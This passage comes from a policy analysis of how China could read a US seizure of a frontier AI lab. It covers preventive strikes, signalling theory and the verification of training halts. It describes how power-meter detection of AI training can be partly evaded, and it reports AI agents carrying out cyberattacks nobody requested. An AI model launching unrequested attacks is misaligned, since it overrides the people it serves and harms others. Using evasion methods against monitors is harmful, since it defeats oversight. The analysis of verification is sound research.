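That low threshold depends on giving a lone loser a payoff of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for a state in a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also say that being at an adversary's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state. If a lone loser gets −20, the threshold rises to 21/29, or about 72 percent. Assuming a decisive advantage makes both racing and trusting the wrong rival more dangerous.

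In another of their examples, the decision to build superintelligence depends on the risk of attack. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence instead, which Washington considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If going ahead also carries a 15 percent chance of provoking a disastrous war, the combined risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice. With a 5 percent chance of war, the combined risk is only 14.5 percent, and the United States would still go ahead.

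The argument depends on how readily governments attack a rival's program. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A decision by a real government is better evidence, because players in a game do not risk the destruction of their cities.

### American plans against the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s the United States was far stronger than China and knew that China was working on a nuclear weapon. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered stopping the program. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program were the two issues most on the president's mind. Burr and Richelson write that the administration also began a huge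 effort to find out what China was building.

The National Security Archive (2001) reports that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites and sending covert paramilitary teams. They also discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. When Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington in September 1963, Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could carry several hundred men to the distant sites without being shot down.

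American officials also wanted to know what Moscow would do. According to the history magazine Origins, they asked the Soviet ambassador in 1963 whether his government would tolerate it if American bombers destroyed China's nuclear and missile sites. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action.

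Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant. Burr and Richelson think he meant joint political and, if necessary, military action. Lawrence Freedman argues that he had no specific plan and was not really pressing for a strike. Other records make the military reading plausible. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, spoke of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) takes this to mean a bombing that the two superpowers would pass off as a mistake. Khrushchev showed no interest in helping, even though he was quarreling bitterly with Mao.

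Meanwhile, State Department officials were concluding that a Chinese bomb would change little. According to the National Security Archive, a major study from October 1963 held that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) summarizes the department's reasoning. The United States would keep an advantage too large for even Chinese intercontinental missiles to remove. China would probably go on probing its neighbors' defenses, fighting small border wars and supporting revolutionaries. The study recommended no change in policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favorably.

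In April 1964 the department's planners studied an attack on the facilities. They doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites, and they expected a successful attack to put the facilities out of action for perhaps four or five years before China could rebuild them. The benefits did not seem to justify the political damage and the risk of a wider war.

On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they left open striking the sites if war broke out for another reason. They also agreed that Bundy should approach the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. When Bundy did so later that month, Dobrynin indicated that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16.

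American officials had little doubt that China would eventually succeed in building a bomb, so *p* was high. They held back because the expected loss was bearable, an attack might only delay the program, and nobody could be sure how Moscow would react. Closer study of what the bomb would let China do weakened much of Kennedy's early alarm. Chinese leaders might likewise become less anxious about a seized lab once their own experts had studied it, especially if those experts agreed with Di Dongsheng about AGI or with Fearon about nuclear deterrence.

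China would have more reason for caution than the United States had when it considered attacking China in 1964. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, whereas the United States could today. That makes an open strike on a seized lab unlikely. The 1964 case is a weaker guide to deniable sabotage, which Washington also considered, because sabotage would now be much easier to attempt at a distance.

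The case of China's bomb also does not test Katzke and Futerman's main assumption. American officials never concluded that the bomb would let China dominate the United States. If Beijing expected superintelligence to let Washington dominate China, it would face a much larger loss than Johnson's advisers did.

### A guarded lab and a single target

Central control would affect theft and sabotage differently. A thief needs only one badly guarded lab, but a saboteur who wants to stop American AI development has to stop all the leading labs. Suppose there are five labs with similar models, and a rival has a 30 percent chance of robbing each one and a 30 percent chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent, merging the labs changes the rival's chances as follows:

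| Arrangement | Steals a frontier model | Stops all frontier work |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate labs | 83% | 0.2% |
| One merged project, no better guarded | 30% | 30% |
| One merged project, much better guarded (10% for each) | 10% | 10% |

Merging the labs makes the weights harder to steal even if security doesn't improve, because they are kept in fewer places. It also makes sabotage realistic where it was nearly impossible before. Katzke and Futerman warn that the centralization needed for tight security would make a project more vulnerable to a single military attack. Mueller considers the size and variety of the American AI industry one of its main protections, and advises against creating single points of failure.

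The government could spread a merged project over several sites and keep reserve computing power and backup copies of its models. This would make the project harder to stop, but each additional site and copy would need guarding. If Washington seized only one lab and left the others running, a rival state could not stop American AI development by sabotaging that lab, though it might still try if it thought the lab was far ahead.

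Government ownership could also discourage attacks by making the response more predictable. An American president might hesitate to retaliate for a break-in at a private company, but would find it harder to ignore an attack on a national security facility. Mueller's caution about attribution applies, since the threat works only if Washington can tell who was responsible. In a secret project under pressure, engineers might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, and officials could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

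Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project plan from the start for stolen weights and threats of military action. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. For example, Washington could guard the weights closely but leave the data centers above ground and within Beijing's reach, so that Beijing would know it could still stop the project. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable in this way, because its AI industry is so large and has so many duplicate parts, most of them privately owned. Merging the labs under government control would remove much of that difficulty.

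## How a rival could tell a safety-motivated seizure from a race-motivated one

If Washington seized a frontier lab to contain a dangerous model, it would probably say so. It would probably also claim to have acted for safety if it wanted to win a race, because a rival that believed the claim would be less likely to start a crash program or sabotage the lab. Chinese leaders would expect the same claim in either case, so they could not infer the motive from it.

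Jervis, who set out the spiral and deterrence models, also divided the evidence that governments have about one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act, such as a speech or a diplomatic note, that gets its meaning from a shared understanding. A deceiver can send one as easily as anyone else. An index is hard to fake because it comes from the fact itself. An announcement that a lab has stopped training is a signal, while the heat from its data centers is closer to an index, because chips under full load give off heat whatever the government announces. Even an index can mislead if the government being watched knows about it. American officials who knew that Chinese satellites were measuring heat at one site could move the training to another.

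### What makes a signal believable

Costly signals can still be informative. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they pay up front, for example to mobilize troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment that they would be punished for breaking, usually by voters. After a seizure, Washington could sink costs by building an expensive safety-testing center. It could tie its hands by publicly promising that the lab would train no new models until independent scientists agreed.

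The signal doesn't have to be expensive for everyone. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that it can be free for an honest government as long as a dishonest one would find it costly. Chinese leaders could tell the two motives apart if:

cost to a safety-motivated government < benefit of being believed < cost to a racing government

A signal can reveal a government's motive if only a government with that motive gains by sending it, which game theorists call a separating condition. Suppose Washington gains 5 if China believes it seized the lab for safety, and the signal is a halt to training that China can check. A safety-motivated government loses only 1 by halting, since it wanted to stop anyway, so it gains 5 − 1 = 4 overall and halts. A racing government would lose 8, since it seized the lab in order to train, so it would end up with 5 − 8 = −3 and keeps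 training instead. If China sees a halt, it can conclude that the motive was safety.

A press statement costs both governments nothing. Each gains 5 by issuing one, so both do, and China's opinion stays where it was.

Real governments are less predictable. Suppose a safety-motivated government would halt 90 percent of the time, and a racing one would halt 20 percent of the time, perhaps because of a technical problem. A halt is then 4.5 times as likely if the motive is safety. If Beijing had put the chance of a safety motive at 40 percent, the halt would raise it to 75 percent.

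### Why the condition is hard to meet

The example assumes that both kinds of government would gain equally from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that an aggressive government gains more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, because the aggressive government keeps its chance to dominate everyone else. If being believed is worth 5 to a safety-motivated government but 20 to a racing one, the racing government can lose 8 by halting and still come out 12 ahead.

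Sunk costs are an even worse signal of motive, because they can be about the same for both governments. If a testing center costs either government 6, the safety-motivated government will not build it for a benefit of 5, but the racing government will build it for a benefit of 20. A rival that took the expense as proof of good faith would therefore mistake the racing government for the safety-motivated one. Patell and Guest consider sunk costs poorly suited to this kind of reassurance, since money already spent does not change what a government will want to do once it has the advantage.

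A halt is more promising because a racing government loses more the longer it lasts. Suppose a racing government loses 2 for each month of halted training and a safety-motivated one loses 0.25, with the same benefits of 20 and 5. The racing government would fake a halt of up to 10 months if that would convince China, while the safety-motivated government would keep one going for up to 20. Only a halt of between 10 and 20 months would therefore let China distinguish them. A halt that long could use up the whole seven-month lead that jhallard estimates before China could tell which kind of government it faced.

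Yoder thinks reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A state that really intends to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a promise to fight, but a state that wants to look peaceful usually has to give up something it could also use against other countries, such as weapons or an economic advantage. A government that really seizes a lab for safety but refuses to give up anything like this will look much like one that seizes it to race.

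A rising state's cooperation is also hard to interpret because even a hostile one has good reason to cooperate while others can still stop it. Yoder cites China in the early 2000s, when American observers could not tell whether it was cooperating sincerely or to avoid opposition until it was stronger. If the US government halted an American lab, Beijing would have much the same doubt about Washington's motives.

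A tied-hands signal depends on someone being willing to punish a broken promise. The evidence that the public would do so is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found such punishment could make assurances credible. Even if the public usually punishes broken assurances, a president who restarted a seized lab to beat China might well gain votes.

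CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. Besides tied hands and sunk costs, the brief describes installment costs, which a government will incur in the future, such as tracking how data centers use their AI chips. It also describes reducible costs, which a government incurs up front but can recover through its later conduct. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

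A rival could not tell from most of CSET's examples why a government had seized a lab. A racing government would also want test facilities and models it could understand, because it would need its AI to work. Chip accounts would be more informative if Beijing could check them. CSET warns that openness can conflict with security, and that a government sending several signals at once may contradict itself.

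### Acts that Beijing could watch

Chinese analysts would look at what the government did with the lab. The table sets out what each motive would lead them to expect.

| Observable act | If the motive is safety | If the motive is racing | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large training runs stop, though existing models may still serve users | Training continues or grows | Only with access to the site or its power supply |
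| Power use at the data centers | Falls, or loses the rhythm of training | Stays high or rises | Satellites can help show whether a large site is running, but not what it is doing |
| Agency in charge | A civilian testing or safety body | The Pentagon or an intelligence agency | Yes, though another agency could hold the real power |
| Staff publications | Safety findings still appear | Almost everything stops | Yes |
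| Other American labs | The same limits bind them | They keep training, or give the project their chips and staff | The orders may be public, but compliance is harder to check |
| Foreign inspectors | May enter under strict rules | Stay out | Yes |
| Chip controls on China | Probably tighten, to stop China from catching up during the halt | Tighten, to widen the lead | Yes, but both motives predict it |

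Limits on the other American labs would be among the most informative signs. A type of model dangerous enough to justify a seizure would also be dangerous at a competing company, so a government worried about safety would have a reason to stop every lab from building it. A government trying to win a race would lose much of its lead if it did that. Seizing one lab while letting the others train freely would look more like a quarrel with that company or an attempt to acquire its work.

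The choice of agency is easier for a rival to see, but also easier to fake. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. If that command took over a lab, Beijing would find it hard to believe the motive was safety. Putting a civilian in charge would reassure Beijing less than putting a general in charge would alarm it, because a government that was racing could easily appoint a civilian too.

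What the lab publishes is also an ambiguous sign. A government worried about safety would want to keep dangerous methods secret, as would a government trying to win a race, so silence about how to build stronger models would fit either motive. Rivals might be mildly reassured if the lab kept publishing research on how to control models, but a racing lab could publish that too.

Beijing could infer little about the motive for a seizure from tighter chip controls, because either motive would make them likely. They might still worsen relations. Chinese officials already see the controls as containment, and new ones issued in the same week as a seizure would make a safety explanation harder to believe, even if it were true.

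A rival would learn much more about a government's motive from its decision to admit foreign inspectors than from a refusal. Suppose a safety-motivated government would admit them 20 percent of the time and a racing government 1 percent of the time. If Beijing initially put the chance of a safety motive at 40 percent, admission would raise that estimate to about 93 percent. A refusal would lower it only to about 35 percent, because most safety-motivated governments would also refuse, out of concern that inspectors might learn how to build the model the government was trying to contain.

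### Checking that a lab has stopped

Satellite imaging is the only monitoring method here that needs no American permission. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is feasible within a year to use ordinary images to detect data center construction and infrared images to detect whether the centers are running. A working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. But the images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from another kind, and may not even distinguish a data center from other industrial buildings.

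*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Frontier labs use far more than that, and their largest campuses are well known, so China could watch them. Smaller sites would be harder to rule out. The paper cites an Epoch AI project that looked only for large sites and located the data centers holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but hundreds of thousands or more still had no known owner.

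A rival also couldn't tell from satellites whether a lab was training a new model or only running its existing models for customers, because both use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A meter on the power supply might show the difference. In training, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chips running models for customers don't share such a cycle.

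In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to find this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a site that never trained would produce about three false alarms a day, so a verifier would need to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

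Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the work done per cycle defeated the method, hiding up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 percent.

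A meter therefore comes close to satisfying the separating condition. It would place little burden on an honest government, while a racing government would have to stop training, risk discovery or use roughly two to four times as much compute. But the results come from simulations rather than a real data center, and other computing work with a similar rhythm could set off a false alarm. The US government would also have to let someone install the meter and protect it from tampering.

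On-site inspectors could learn more, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could use inspections now, though they take a lot of labor and don't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but the framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

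Remote inspection might be easier for a government to accept. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells data center staff where to point the camera. The walkthroughs are meant to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are, but the paper suggests that such methods could later help monitor international AI agreements. If Washington wanted foreign data centers to accept these checks, it would find it harder to justify refusing them at a seized American lab.

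Even if the lab halted all large training runs, its researchers could still use existing models to design better training methods for later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines agreements that limit research as well as training. Under these agreements, inspectors could review the code of any training still allowed to make sure it used no new methods. Rules about training data would be harder to write, because it is hard to define what counts as an improvement. And a government that would not show its code to an American competitor would be very unlikely to show it to China.

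The surest way to halt training is to turn off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole data center from one place, and inspectors can then confirm that it stays off. But customers would lose access to the lab's existing models, and the government would have to compensate the company or let it lose the revenue. Stopping training while keeping the existing models available would be much cheaper for an honest government, but harder for a rival to check.

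### What a verified halt would leave open

Even if China could be certain that training had stopped, the American government could have mixed motives. Some officials might support a seizure because they feared the model, others because they wanted to keep it from China, and a president might agree with both groups. There might then be no single real motive for China to identify. Yoder also notes that a rival may not know what issue a cooperative act is about. A halt might show that Washington was concerned about AI escaping human control without revealing anything about how it meant to treat China.

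To choose a response, Beijing mainly needs to know whether the United States would keep its own AI development limited if China did the same. A US government with mixed motives could show that it would by accepting limits that applied to both countries and that each could check. China could then respond to that conduct without determining whether the US government still wanted to win.

Motives can also change after an election, which Patell and Guest call a type shift. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump assured Xi that their countries would have no trouble while both men remained in power, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This assurance also gave Beijing a reason to worry about what would happen once either man left, and Trump had two years left in office. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and one analyst told CNA that this made it harder for him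 to deliver on his promises.

If Beijing were 75 percent sure that Trump had seized a lab for safety, and thought there was then a 60 percent chance that his successor would keep the halt in place, it would see only a 45 percent chance of the halt surviving the change of president. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than an executive order. Permanent meters or inspectors would make a reversal easier to detect, because a new president who wanted to race would have to remove them or train models while being monitored. China would not need to trust the next president if it could count on learning of a policy change early enough to respond. For the same reason, how long progress stays hidden matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing companies.

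The stored model is the hardest problem, because even a government that sincerely halted training would still have the weights, the chips and the staff's knowledge. Patell and Guest use the term "power shift" for the problem that a promise made under today's constraints may not bind a state that later becomes much stronger. A government could stop training for a year and then use the lab's best model to attack Chinese networks within hours.

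Washington could delete the weights, but inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained. It could train the model on instructions to respect other countries' sovereignty, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can undo that training with little effort. They also suggest escrow, in which the United States would put up valuable assets and lose them if it broke its commitment. They admit that the assets might look small beside the gains from dominating every other country.

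This problem would become less serious over time in some cases. If jhallard is right that a leading model falls behind the frontier within a quarter, the weights from a lab that had really stopped would threaten China less each month. This would not reassure China much if the lab had already built something far ahead of everyone else, which is one of the main reasons a government might seize it.

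In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose removing the advantage altogether. They point out that sharing a model costs almost nothing, because it is software, but that a country could secretly keep a better one for itself. They therefore propose that both governments create the world's best lab together, use its models equally and divide the computing power for running them. A government that had seized a lab would have something to contribute, though it seems very unlikely either country would agree. The proposal would make deception harder, but each country would still need to check that the other was not secretly running a better lab.

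### The channels that opened in 2026

The two governments began building ways to talk about such dangers in September 2026. After Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call super intelligence. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders ended their meeting without a formal AI agreement.

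An American president could use the channel to explain a seizure, but nobody has said publicly whether a seizure would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel was not yet operating by mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a plan in a November 10 speech, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release. If officials in both countries agreed on what makes a model dangerous, Beijing could better judge whether American evidence justified a seizure.

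Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails," as Frudd reports. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in AI-assisted military decisions. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, reporting that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control.

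A promise that neither government has written down only weakly binds them, since each can later give a different account of it. The guardrail that Bessent described would also not apply to a seized lab's main work, because the lab could train ever stronger models without breaking a rule about who makes military decisions.

American officials were also treating AI as a race. Three days before the summit, Washington had issued its rule on rented chips in foreign data centers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent was leading the AI talks with China while his own department was helping to limit China's AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. After the summit, Bessent said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead," and Trump told reporters that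 "whoever wins SI wins." If these officials later said they had seized a lab only for safety, Beijing could quote these statements against them.

The administration has also resisted the kind of agreement that would make verification easier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios would probably object to Chinese inspectors in an American lab on the same grounds.

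Still, a working channel could be useful if Washington used it to tell Beijing what to look for. Patell and Guest find private assurances unconvincing on their own, but they think diplomacy can help prepare stronger commitments. Before seizing a lab, American officials could give Beijing a list of the data centers that would shut down and the date for each. China could check much of that by satellite within days. Beijing would know that the explanation was false if the sites kept giving off heat, and would have some reason to listen to the rest if they cooled.

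## Acts of restraint that rivals believed or disbelieved

Rivals have sometimes believed governments that announced restraint. Moscow believed President Kennedy in 1963 when he pledged not to be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Western governments slowly came to believe Gorbachev after he announced troop cuts in 1988. But the Soviet Union suspected a trap in 1946 when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and some Soviet officials suspected that the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a cover story. When the heads of American AI labs called for slower development in September 2026, China's government and state newspapers treated the call as a move against China.

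### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by a committee of American officials and scientists, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, with the plants spread among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would take that as a clear warning and would still have plants of their own. Under this plan, countries would have agreed in advance on what a seizure meant, which no treaty does for AI labs.

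President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also put the steps in an order that favored the United States. Other countries would first accept the controls and open their uranium deposits and nuclear plants to the authority. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the few it had and hand over the rest of its know-how.

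Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. He proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons, under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. His plan included no international inspectors, and he refused to give up the veto.

Each proposal left one side vulnerable first. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to give up its secret bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and to trust Washington to give them up as the last step. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm within months, while Stalin's crash program, by then ten months old, could continue in secret. American engineers would still know how to build bombs, but Washington might not realize it needed them until it was too late.

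The Soviets had other reasons to be suspicious. Western governments would probably control the authority, and a survey of Soviet uranium sites could help American planners choose targets. On July 1, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of ships at Bikini Atoll. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

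In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from the Baruch Plan that radical schemes for international control of dangerous technologies can win broad support, but that the support can be weak and cynical. Soviet officials therefore had some reason to doubt how many Americans meant the offer. A fairer order of steps might have eased that doubt, but if Holloway is right that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered, he still would not have agreed.

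### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defense, without making this conditional on Soviet action. Over the next few years the Army destroyed its stocks, including the agents that cause anthrax, tularemia and Q fever, and fungi meant for enemy wheat and rice. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the program, became a cancer laboratory. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but provided for no inspections.

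The Soviet Union was expanding its own program around the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) traces the modern program to the early 1970s. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992.

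Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and thought the Americans had only hidden their program better. The book is useful evidence of what people inside the Soviet program told one another, but Alibek joined in 1975, after the expansion had begun, so it is poor evidence of why the leadership expanded the program. The story of a hidden American program also gave the staff an excuse for violating a treaty. Russia has kept many of the relevant archives closed, so Leitenberg and Zilinskas had to rely heavily on interviews.

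American deception may have encouraged the disbelief. In the 1960s the FBI used an Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent to give Soviet military intelligence false information about nerve gas. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American counterintelligence also planted false reports of secret work on biological weapons. Soviet officials who received such reports could have trusted them over a president's speech. But only circumstantial evidence suggests that the reports reached the officials who made the decision and changed their minds.

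Soviet leaders could also have expanded the program without misjudging Nixon. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, promoted genetic engineering for weapons, which brought money to a field that had fallen behind the West. Or the leaders may have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead, since nobody would inspect them. Disbelief and opportunism would both have led to a larger program, so its growth does not show which one motivated them.

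The expansion is well documented, and Alibek's account makes it likely that some officials disbelieved Nixon. The evidence that their disbelief caused the expansion is much weaker, and the evidence that American deception caused it is weaker still.

Nixon's act was also a poor signal. The United States gave up little, because a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for biological ones. Soviet observers could confirm that the Army had destroyed particular stocks, but they could not rule out a hidden laboratory, which might be small and look like a vaccine plant. China would have the same problem with deleted model weights, because it could not rule out a hidden copy.

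### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and on July 2 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5.

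Kennedy gave up little when he promised in 1963 not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and could keep testing underground. Even a president determined to win the arms race could have made the same promise, so Khrushchev could infer little about Kennedy's motives from it.

Khrushchev could rely on the promise anyway because he could check it. An atmospheric test sends shock waves and fallout far beyond the testing country, so Moscow would soon have known about a violation and could have resumed its own tests. Amitai Etzioni's *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) describes the series of small concessions that the two governments exchanged that year, none of which required either side to risk much.

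On July 31 the Chinese government, by contrast, called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the nuclear monopoly of the states that already had the bomb. China was more than a year from its first test, which it planned to carry out in the atmosphere. Its suspicion had some basis, since Kennedy was also sounding out Moscow about action against the Chinese program.

The Soviet Union gave up little under the treaty because it already had a tested arsenal, while China would have had to give up the quickest way to get one. China is also behind in AI, so it could see a freeze that Washington considered even-handed as an attempt to keep it behind.

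### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever the West did. He promised to withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Units equipped to force river crossings would leave too.

Kydd, whose trust game appeared in an earlier section, treats Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals. The Soviet economy was struggling, so even a hostile Soviet government would have wanted to save money by cutting its forces. But a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks and river-crossing units that Gorbachev withdrew, while one planning only to defend itself could spare many of them. Western governments could also watch the forces leave.

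Even so, the United States was slow to believe Gorbachev. George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989 and spent months reviewing policy toward Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, worried that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance. Later that year the Soviet Union let its allies' communist governments fall without sending troops, which was probably more persuasive than the speech. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe and allowed inspections.

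That was almost two years after Gorbachev's speech. If Washington seized a lab to halt its work for six months, the halt would end long before China developed similar trust. The government could send a stronger signal by dismantling part of the data center meant for the lab's next training run, since a government racing to build more advanced AI would have the most use for that data center.

### The labs' call to slow down

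On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that AI was beginning to help build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wanted labs to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He did not propose stopping training. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him.

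The essay also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him as wanting to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible," so that democracies have room to slow down. Anthropic had argued in an earlier paper that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

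Chinese officials and state media responded within two days. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China Daily compared the three executives' plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It alleged that the plan was meant to blunt China's progress, win favorable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition."

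Other Chinese critics argued that the call required nothing of the companies. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times in another article. This criticism was less accurate by the end of the month, when OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported.

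On September 14, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese state standards body published a framework warning that AI was tending toward "recursive self-improvement," the process Amodei feared. Regulators had helped draft it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China has also held back its own companies, which delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while officials finished the rules, according to CNA. So Beijing could share Amodei's concern about the technology and still reject his account of his motives.

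Its suspicion was partly right, since Amodei openly wanted to preserve the American lead. But a company could ask for both a slowdown and chip controls whether it sincerely feared runaway AI and Chinese dominance or cared only about its own lead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that a company is mainly concerned with safety rather than with its lead. If both kinds of company would make the joint request 60 percent of the time, Beijing could learn nothing about the motive from it. But if a company mainly concerned with safety would ask for a slowdown and looser chip controls 20 percent of the time, and one mainly concerned with its lead would do so 2 percent of the time, that request would raise Beijing's estimate of a safety motive to about 71 percent. The company would also have to accept a danger that Amodei considers grave.

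### The delays of November 30

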